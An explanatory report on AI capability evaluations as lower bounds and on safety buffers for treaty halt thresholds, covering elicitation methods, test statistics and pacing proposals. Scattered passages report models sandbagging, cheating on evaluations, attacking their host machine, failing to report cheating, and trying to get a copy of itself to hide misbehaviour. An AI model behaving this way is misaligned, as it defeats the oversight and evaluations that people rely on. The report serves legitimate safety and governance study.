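# AI capability tests as lower bounds, and safety buffers below treaty halt thresholds

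## How a capability test could stop an AI project

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate frontier models (the most advanced at the time) to learn whether they could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into protected computer networks or do AI research on their own. Several researchers have proposed giving the results legal force. A treaty, or the charter (founding agreement) of a joint AI project, would require training to halt once a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability.

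A rule that stops a project when a model reaches a set test score relies on a measurement that tends to be too low, because a model often does better under conditions other than the ones the testers chose. If the charter makes no allowance for this, the project may continue with a dangerous model. A generous allowance reduces that risk, but it will sometimes stop the project over a model that posed no danger, and the states that funded the project will expect an explanation.

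### One hacking task, several scores

Suppose testers put a small web server on a closed network and hide a password in a file on it. The server's one flaw is that its login form sends whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so a carefully worded entry can make the database return its contents. The model gets the server's address, a plain request to find the password, and a limit of ten commands. It passes if it reports the right password. A real evaluation has dozens of such tasks, from easy to very hard, and the score is the share the model solves.

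A model that fails the test may pass after elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The easiest method is prompting. Testers rewrite the request, explain that the exercise is authorised (which may get past a trained refusal) and advise the model to look at the login form first. Testers can also add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, take many steps and check its work. With a scaffold, the model is no longer limited to ten commands. It can write a short program that tries a thousand different entries, keep notes on what failed and test the password before reporting it.

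Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen kind of task, which changes the model itself. After training on a few thousand solved hacking exercises, it may find the flaw even with the original bare request. Testers can also give a model more computing time without changing it. They let it reason for hours instead of minutes, or they run it fifty times and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Counting this way is fair if the concern is an attacker who needs to get in only once.

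METR (2024), an organisation that tests frontier models, gave several reasons for actively eliciting a model's abilities during testing. Someone may steal the model and fine-tune it. Even if theft is impossible, testers can hardly put an upper limit on what users might get the model to do with ingenious prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

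A score therefore describes a model and its test conditions together. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses the word "evaluation" for the whole measurement process, including the tasks, test conditions and grading. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the things that make an assessment's findings valid. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with the best elicitation a relevant actor could apply. The size of the gap depends a good deal on who counts as a relevant actor, because a thief who holds a copy of the model can fine-tune it however they like, while an ordinary customer may only be able to write better prompts.

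### From a score to a halt

Imagine that two states found a joint laboratory and agree that it must never train a model able to take over a well-defended company network without human help. The true level of ability at which a model could do this is the danger line, and the sentence in the charter that describes it is the halt threshold. Nobody can observe the danger line directly, so the founders need a measurable stand-in. They commission a set of 100 hacking tasks, and their experts judge that a model which solves 80 of them when fully elicited has reached the line. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

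The founders then set an alert threshold, the measured score at which the charter requires action, at 60. The 20 points between the alert threshold and the danger line are the safety buffer. Testers examine the model at fixed points during training and report a score. If the score is 60 or more, training stops, and a board drawn from both states decides whether and on what terms it may resume.

The founders tied the stop to a test score instead of leaving it to the board's judgement. One reason for doing so comes from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a July 2026 critique of a scenario in which the United States and China each gain the means to destroy the other's AI computing capacity. The critique faults the scenario for having no procedure for the two governments to decide what to prohibit. It contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar shows both sides whether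 missiles are in the air. For AI, the corresponding signal would be the verdict of a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". A score agreed in advance is meant to work more like radar, but it would not reassure anyone for long if the test missed some of a system's capabilities.

Poor measurement is one reason for a buffer, but stopping may also be slow or unreliable. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares late intervention to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Similarly, a laboratory with perfect tests would still need a buffer if its model could improve between tests, or if the order to stop took weeks to carry out.

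Testing with a buffer can go wrong in two ways. A missed crossing occurs when a model passes the danger line without triggering an alert. A false halt occurs when a stop is ordered for a model that, even when fully elicited, is below the danger line by more than a distance set in advance. In the example, the founders set that distance at 20 points, the same as the buffer.

| Tasks solved when fully elicited | Tasks solved in the test | Outcome under the charter |
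|---|---|---|
| 85 | 55 | Training continues: a missed crossing |
| 85 | 66 | Training stops, after the model has crossed the line |
| 70 | 62 | Training stops: an early halt |
| 45 | 61 | Training stops: a false halt |

In the top row, the elicitation gap is 30 points, which exceeds the 20-point buffer. A model with a true ability of 80 or more can score below 60 only if its gap is more than 20 points. In the bottom row, the test overstated the model's ability, perhaps because the training data contained solutions to some of the tasks and the model recalled answers to problems it could not have solved if they were new.

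The model with a true level of 70 had also not reached the danger line, and its developers might well complain about being halted. But the buffer is meant to stop projects shortly before the line. Unless the parties agree beforehand how far below the line a halt can come, any halt short of it can be described as either a mistake or the buffer working as intended, and each state will pick the description that suits it.

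### Halting rules on offer

Wagman (2026) describes an alert threshold in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on early warning signs, such as rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities and growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs indicate that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before it arrives. The article gives no scores or distances. Other authors have described such mechanisms in more detail.

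#### A centralised government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a scenario in which the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) grew by a certain amount. The project would halt development or deployment when a model crossed a "tripwire" capability, and would resume only once it had effective countermeasures in place. She wants the project to detect these capabilities with "limit evals", which test whether a model can do things that could lead to a real catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through designing and deploying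 a biological weapon. She notes that many existing tests are set far below that level.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run at once, without waiting for a test score. They would do this through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, so that the model could not manipulate that colleague. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the President could also order a halt. The project would also have to pass checkpoints before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before any expansion of the model's permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe. The board would have to approve it by a supermajority, so the project would stay paused if a test were inconclusive.

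Hastings-Woodhouse calls evaluations unreliable and warns of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. She also says that clear evidence that the science of evaluation cannot mature in time should be enough to trigger a pause. Her design puts a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that force a pause. Crossing the lower threshold leads to a report to the leadership, and the automatic stop comes only at the upper one. She does not quantify the buffer or say how far a test might understate a model's capabilities at the point where the pause is due.

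#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and adds its own. The proposed treaty would set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model comes under supervision. Public AI safety institutes would audit every model above the threshold during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, participating states would have to ensure that its development paused. Those states would need to include the United States and China. Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty would not exempt a joint international laboratory.

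The trigger here is an expert judgement, with test results as one input. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does. If they can reach neither conclusion, the first condition is unmet but no pause is required, and weak tests will often leave them in that position. The review describes two ways to assign the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests demanding enough that a positive result would persuade policymakers to intervene, for example a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

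Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt can significantly shift a model's results, and they quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. But the treaty's provisions include no margin for tests that understate a model's capabilities.

#### Pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 the argument moved towards "pacing", or controlling the speed of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government would start by its own decision, without needing a test score. The second would require companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers and on published safety research. Auditors would measure the capabilities of the companies' internal models, possibly with the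 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The government would tighten or loosen the requirement accordingly, so a rising score would slow a company down gradually. One variant of the third option is closer to a tripwire, because it would bar any model above a set index score from use in AI research. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, which would have to stay below a ceiling.

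Lifland and colleagues worry that a company might train its models to do badly on tests of research ability in order to escape tighter limits. They think auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of such training. They add no safety margin for an honest test that underestimates a model's ability. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where AI fully automates software engineering, but they warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that point, it may have passed more dangerous milestones as well. Two of the five authors have since made a limit on research computing their main plan, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains.

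Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has moved some way towards a capability trigger. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. But Lifland (2026), who would rather limit computing, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei also favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Such a rule needs sound measurements of both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

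### No such treaty exists yet

As of December 2026, no binding treaty requires anyone to stop training a model because of a capability test. Scholefield and colleagues note that the first legally binding international treaty on AI was the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. That convention sets no capability level at which training must end. The accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

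The closest thing to a working trigger is a domestic US executive order. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, says the order has security officials build a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", but the label does not halt its training. Efforts between the US and China are at an earlier stage. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is still recommending that the two governments use their existing dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid capability growth. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that pacing is a popular idea but nobody has settled what it would mean in practice.

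Suppose the two states with the joint laboratory had ratified their charter. The newest model solves 58 of the 100 tasks, and the alert threshold is 60. The testers had one week with the model, used a standard scaffold, tried a handful of prompts and did no fine-tuning. One state's delegate says there is no alert because the score is below the threshold. The other asks what the model would have scored after two months of work by people who badly wanted it to succeed. The score might have been 61 or even 85, and the delegates have to decide whether training may continue.

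## What a test result proves and what it leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the argument on which the delegate who distrusts the score of 58 would rely. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model completes a task in a test, it has the ability to do that task.
2. If it fails, the failure shows only that the testers' method did not get it to succeed.
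3. Testers cannot try every method, because the possible prompts, scaffolds and training sets are endless and people keep inventing new ones.
4. A score therefore sets a floor under the model's ability, but no ceiling above it.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, know of no principled way to tell when testers have found everything a model can do. They cite a hacking benchmark on which one model's score rose from 5% to 71% after other researchers gave it a better scaffold. They also note that a model can learn a missing skill from text it reads while working. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might still complete the whole task.

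If the argument is right, test scores are stronger evidence for halting under the charter than for continuing. A score of 62 is good evidence that the model can do at least that much, which supports a halt, but a score of 58 is poor evidence that it can do no more, even though the charter allows work to continue at that score.

### Passing without the ability

A model can pass a test in several ways that have little to do with the skill being tested, so even the claim that seems the safest of the four, that a success proves an ability, can be wrong.

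A model that passes a test may have seen the answers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular set of programming tasks. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that staff considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled from the program's release notes a software option that the tests required but the task description did not mention. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models write out complete test questions, with answers, that appear nowhere in their input. The paper proposes recomputing each score with every leaked question marked wrong, which gives a more trustworthy lower bound.

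A model with tools can also look for a shortcut during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched old test records for cheating. Some models had found walkthroughs online, and others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. They found such cheating in at least 4.8% of the records on one hacking benchmark, and in 0.3% or less on two others. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found far more. In 67% of the runs on one science benchmark, there was evidence that a shortcut was exposed and that the model exploited it. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00, where 1.00 is the full mark.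 These figures come from tasks with a known shortcut, so they can't be applied to the average test, but they show that an unchecked score can be worthless as a lower bound.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them hack into simulated systems. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a score, and to the best of their knowledge they have not missed a cheat.

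Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these numbers robust. The 11.3 hours is the natural choice for a lower bound, but it may well be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. In a hacking test, the shortcut can even be evidence of the dangerous skill. Some of the models AISI tested attacked the machine they were running on instead of the intended target, and succeeding at that also takes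 hacking skill.

Faulty grading can inflate results too. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 attack prompts to Claude Sonnet 4 to see whether it would produce harmful instructions. An AI grader scored 40% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers read the responses to those attacks and found no usable harmful content; the grader had often given credit for neatly structured refusals. One reader's judgement is weak evidence, but two automated graders with a stricter rubric also gave much lower rates, roughly 5% and 12%.

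Riegler and colleagues also show that a success may be due mostly to the scaffold. They built a pipeline around a very small model, with hand-written tools for spotting suspicious code, and it found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without those tools, the same model produced no working crashes and pointed to the right line of code for two of the flaws. The result is a valid lower bound on what anyone who has the full system can do with it. It is weak evidence of what the model can do alone, and a charter that halted model training because of it would be acting on the wrong component.

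Luck also affects test results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, it computed a score for an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had ever run on that task. This composite agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR does not believe anyone could build an agent close to that level if it had only one attempt per task.

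Test tasks may be easier than the real-world work they stand for. METR notes that agents able to finish hour-long programming tasks have made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions should do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set, so real-world performance could be higher or lower. A success therefore proves only that a particular model with a particular scaffold did a particular task, provided that someone has checked how it did it.

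### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose the joint laboratory's testers give the model a single decisive task, taking over a mock company network, and it fails all 60 attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model's true chance of success on each is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 4.9%. A model with any higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such 60-attempt tests, so the testers can report 4.9% as a 95% upper bound. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no success, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

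This is a ceiling obtained from failures alone, but 5% is a high rate for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 60 attempts about 55% of the time, and someone who ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticises developers for giving models only one attempt at tasks that a real user could repeat. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 once it allowed for several attempts. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved fairly easily.

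The calculation also assumes that each failure adds new information. If the scaffold cuts off the model's output just before the password, the testers learn no more from 60 attempts than from one. OpenAI found a real case of this problem when it audited 138 programming tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. In 59.4% of the tasks, engineers found serious faults in the test or the task description. One test rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave. The engineers found this fault by reading the test, and more runs would not have revealed it.

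Most importantly, the 5% bound applies only to the method the testers used. If they did no fine-tuning, the 60 failures don't bound the success rate of a fine-tuned copy. The 95% confidence level accounts for bad luck in the sample of attempts, but not for a bad choice of method.

A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and an 80% chance that their methods would reveal it if it did. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to about 17%. If their methods would reveal it only 30% of the time, the probability drops only to about 41%. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's statement that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. The dispute is over how often the methods would find an ability that is present, and whether anyone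 can know that figure.

### When elicitation can support a ceiling

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues the opposite, that a test can put an upper limit on danger. The post is by Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that bounds how much harm a particular model could do in a particular setting. Redwood accepts that nobody can try every method, but argues that testers only have to do better than the people, or the model, that could cause harm in that setting.

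For human attackers, the post compares the labour and skill of the testers with those of the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team cannot get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists are unlikely to succeed. As better methods appear, the team can read the same publications as the terrorists and run the tests again. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart agree that it could work in principle, but they doubt that any current test is thorough enough. They also point out that nobody outside a government can say what its hackers can do, because that information is secret.

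It is harder to bound what a model might do of its own accord, even if it held back during the test. Redwood Research calls this generalization-bounding elicitation, and the post describes two approaches. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained by its developer to comply with any request, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Both approaches depend on assumptions, and the post discusses their weak points. The right-hand column below applies them to an inspection of the joint laboratory.

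| Assumption | How it could fail | In a treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its setting stay the same, and nobody steals a copy | Someone invents a better scaffold, or a copy gets out | Plausible between tests at one guarded site; further training calls for a new test |
| The testers are better than the people they stand in for | The attacker is a state with secret methods | Plausible for amateurs and small groups, doubtful for states |
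| The testers know the ways in which a model might underperform, and helpful-only training removes most of them | The model imitates an average human, or holds back only on the most important tasks | Partly plausible, if inspectors get a helpful-only version |
| A model that holds back in the test would also hold back on the fine-tuning tasks | It holds back on one rare task that the fine-tuning left out | Plausible for hacking, which has plenty of practice tasks; doubtful for secret cooperation between AI systems |
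| The training rewards the model's best work | Human graders cannot recognise, or demonstrate, work better than their own | Plausible where a computer can check the answer, such as a hidden password |
| The training removes the underperformance | There are too few examples, or the model avoids trying its best strategies | Inspectors can check this in part |

The partial check in the last row is a stress test in which researchers train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Other testers, without the password, then apply their elicitation methods and see how much of the skill they recover. This gives an estimate of how often the methods find an ability that is there, the figure missing from the calculation above. Redwood Research concedes that a model trained to hide a skill may differ from one that came to do so by itself. The test also cannot cover skills that nobody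 has yet elicited from any model.

The post is partly out of date. It judged that models at the time could not hold back selectively, in which case prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither shows that the model hid an ability, but inspectors today could not simply assume that a model does not know how to hide one.

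A treaty could best help inspectors by securing their access to models. AISI already tests some models with the developers' filters switched off and the internet available, to match what a capable attacker could do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version and let it see the model's raw reasoning. But METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. A charter could give inspectors the right to check such statements against training records. Ensuring that the inspectors are skilled enough would be harder. The strongest likely attackers are states, and the two founding states would each have to show the inspectors their best hacking methods or accept inspectors weaker than the attackers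 they stand in for.

### Arguing from inability

Developers have long argued that a model is safe because it is not able to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what that argument would need for hacking. The developer starts with the easiest route to serious harm, such as a technically minded amateur using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. It then picks tasks to stand in for that route, mostly exercises in finding a hidden password. It sets the threshold by measuring how amateurs and apprentices score on those tasks with only an internet search to help them. If the model scores below the threshold, and the testers tried at least as hard to bring out its abilities as that kind of attacker could, the developer concludes that this route poses no unacceptable risk.

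Testing the easiest route to an attack first saves work, because a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people, because a model's skills can be uneven. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model trained on genetic data that might spot biological threats no human would notice.

Goemans and colleagues list the ways their own argument could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on. A state may have a private collection of software flaws and use it to fine-tune a stolen model better than the testers could. People who discover a better scaffold may keep it to themselves. The paper's remedy for the last two problems is to set "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", which amounts to a safety buffer. The argument also assumes some steps without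 evidence, such as the claim that the testers have considered every important source of underperformance.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. That could weaken the conclusion considerably, because an argument that needs five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has about a 77% chance of holding.

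An inability argument also stops working once a model gains the capability in question. In 2024 developers could still rely on this argument for most models. But Riegler and colleagues report that a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do that task, and has to argue from safeguards instead. The joint laboratory would need an inability argument only until its model reached the danger line, but the margin for a wrong assumption would shrink as the model approached that line.

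### Three readings of 58

The delegates' quarrel is easier to follow once they say which kind of claim they take the score to be. (The numbers here are again invented, and the inspectors have ruled out cheating.)

A score of 58 shows that the model can solve at least 58 of the 100 tasks, but not whether it can solve 80, the danger line. The score alone therefore doesn't determine whether training should halt. Training stops if the laboratory must show that its model is safe, and continues if the inspectors must show that it is dangerous.

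To serve as a best estimate of the model's capability, the score must be corrected for what further elicitation would probably add. Suppose a new model scores 58, and earlier models gained 12 points on average after more elicitation, with one in ten gaining 22 or more. The best guess for the new model's true level is then 70, with a one-in-ten chance that it has already reached 80. Continuing means accepting that chance. This reading makes the most use of the evidence, but it requires a record of past gains and some reason to think the new model resembles the old ones.

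A ceiling on a model's score has to specify who is using the model and with what resources. The inspectors might conclude that no group of five people with two months and $100,000 of computing time could get the model above 65. Training could then continue if such groups were the only concern. The finding would not rule out a higher score by an intelligence agency, or by such a group next year with a scaffold that does not exist yet.

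In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as "rough upper-bound estimates" of what the model could do in the real world, because agents had rarely done as well in messy real settings as in tests. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart, since a score can be lower than the best anyone could get from the model on those tasks and still higher than what the model would achieve against a live network with defenders watching. But METR's reading rests on experience and on the assumption that future models will have the same practical difficulties. METR could not determine GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon precisely. Its best estimate, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, was that the model would not fully automate AI research.

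### Human attackers and models acting alone

When the danger is misuse, the attacker's skill limits how much of the model's ability they can use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI models did substantially better than those without, and on several benchmarks they beat experts. But the models often did even better without a human. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where novices who used AI more did not perform better. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

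Trials like these test the people of concern directly, so they can support an upper bound on what novices can do, though only a tentative one. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and, according to its write-up, may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. Novices also aren't necessarily limited by their own skill. Goemans and colleagues point out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around a model, and that this agent could do more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. If the attacker publishes the agent, people with no technical skill can use it too.

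A model acting on its own does not need a human to bring out its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it might use skills its testers never discovered, and that fine-tuning cannot reliably reveal these skills because testers have no examples of attacks that no human has thought of. A model might also fail a test on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of the lower-bound argument for this case, focusing on the ability to tell things apart, which is part of any skill. A model that can distinguish a flawed program from a sound one can always answer as though they looked the same, but enough questions will expose a model that only pretends to distinguish them. So passing shows that the model can draw the distinction, while failing leaves open whether it can. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability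 must assume that the model is cooperating.

The proof does not rule out Redwood Research's approach, because it covers a fixed model that knows how its examiner sees things and answers accordingly. Fine-tuning changes the model, and Mahran counts the result as a different agent. Testers have to find out by experiment whether the fine-tuned copy has stopped hiding the skill.

The distinction matters for the joint laboratory because its charter forbids a model that could take over a company network "without human help". If five skilled people could not get such an attack out of the model, that would not settle whether the model could carry it out unaided. The timing of the risk also differs. Inspectors can test a finished model for misuse before anyone outside uses it, as long as nobody steals it first. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with harmful aims could escape control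 during training or internal use, before the finished model is tested.

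## How far later methods have raised scores

To read the joint laboratory's 58 as a best estimate, the inspectors need to know how many points better methods added to the scores of earlier models. The gains range from zero to more than 60 percentage points. The largest came when the first test was crude, or when nobody had yet trained the model to follow instructions and use tools. Many current models have already been trained as agents that can carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Swapping one competent scaffold for another has often changed these models' scores little, with some large exceptions. More computing time still raises scores a lot on hacking and mathematics tests, but adds almost nothing on some others.

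### Gains expressed as training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be a much larger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain on a hacking test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts gains into a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a new method raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, and a model without the method would need a larger amount, *C′*, to reach the same score. The method's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

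One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. On question answering, it was equivalent to a more than 7-fold increase. Toolformer improved very little on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was equivalent to almost no increase in training computation.

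Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. But the gains were as uneven as Toolformer's. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a more than 26-fold gain on one benchmark and about a twofold gain on two others. AlphaCode, a programming model, improved from solving 6.7% of problems to solving 12.2% after its developers applied six techniques in turn, though three of the steps slightly lowered the score.

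Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments. Those results often allowed only a lower bound, and they warn that the inventors of a method may have picked benchmarks that favor it. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little to raise scores on a particular benchmark, so even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of computation. A trend line they fitted to one set of mathematics results gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high.

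### First competent post-training

A model fresh from its initial training can continue text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and use tools, a stage called post-training. In March 2024, METR measured how much post-training had improved GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering questions with the help of the web. In the same simple scaffold, the model without post-training solved 5±2% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR got a similar improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

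METR then tried to raise the score further by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also trained a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38±6%. The gain was not statistically significant, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable after competent post-training.

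The first gain, from 5% to 30%, is probably somewhat overstated. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent. It also chose tasks it expected to be moderately difficult for its agents, because such tasks show the differences between agents most clearly.

Later results suggest that post-training in 2023 left much room for improvement. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had extra training to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier model without this step, would have needed roughly ten times as much initial training to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. It is unclear whether such training brings out an existing ability or creates a new one, but either way, someone who had stolen GPT-4o and knew the method could have used it.

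A charter may schedule some of the joint laboratory's tests before the model has been post-trained. On METR's tasks, a model scored a sixth as much before post-training as it did afterward. Inspectors who test a model at this earlier stage need either to post-train a copy first or to allow for a much larger gap than they would with a finished model.

### Better scaffolds

The jump in a hacking score that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from Project Naptime, a scaffold that Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's security research team. They applied it to hacking tasks published by Meta. In Meta's test, the model received a program's full source code and had to supply an input that would break it, with no room to reason before answering. Naptime let the model browse the code, run short programs, watch the target in a debugger and take up to 16 steps, and it checked each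 answer automatically.

On buffer-overflow tasks, where an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5% in Meta's paper and 2% when Glazunov and Brand repeated the test. With Naptime, it scored 71% in one attempt and 100% when they counted the best of ten. Extra attempts alone explain little of this, since 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt raised the score only to 20%.

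Their other results were mostly smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 1% to 4% in one attempt, and with 20 attempts it scored 21% with Naptime and 19% without. The gains were probably small because weaker models struggle to string several tool calls together. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 26% in 20 attempts until Glazunov and Brand added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a flaw, which raised its score to as high as 72%. On a second set of tasks, they removed an accidental shortcut and used the same crash detector with and without Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo then improved only from 26% to 32% in one attempt, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 27% to 22%. With 20 attempts, both models gained more than 20 points. The figures have no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance.

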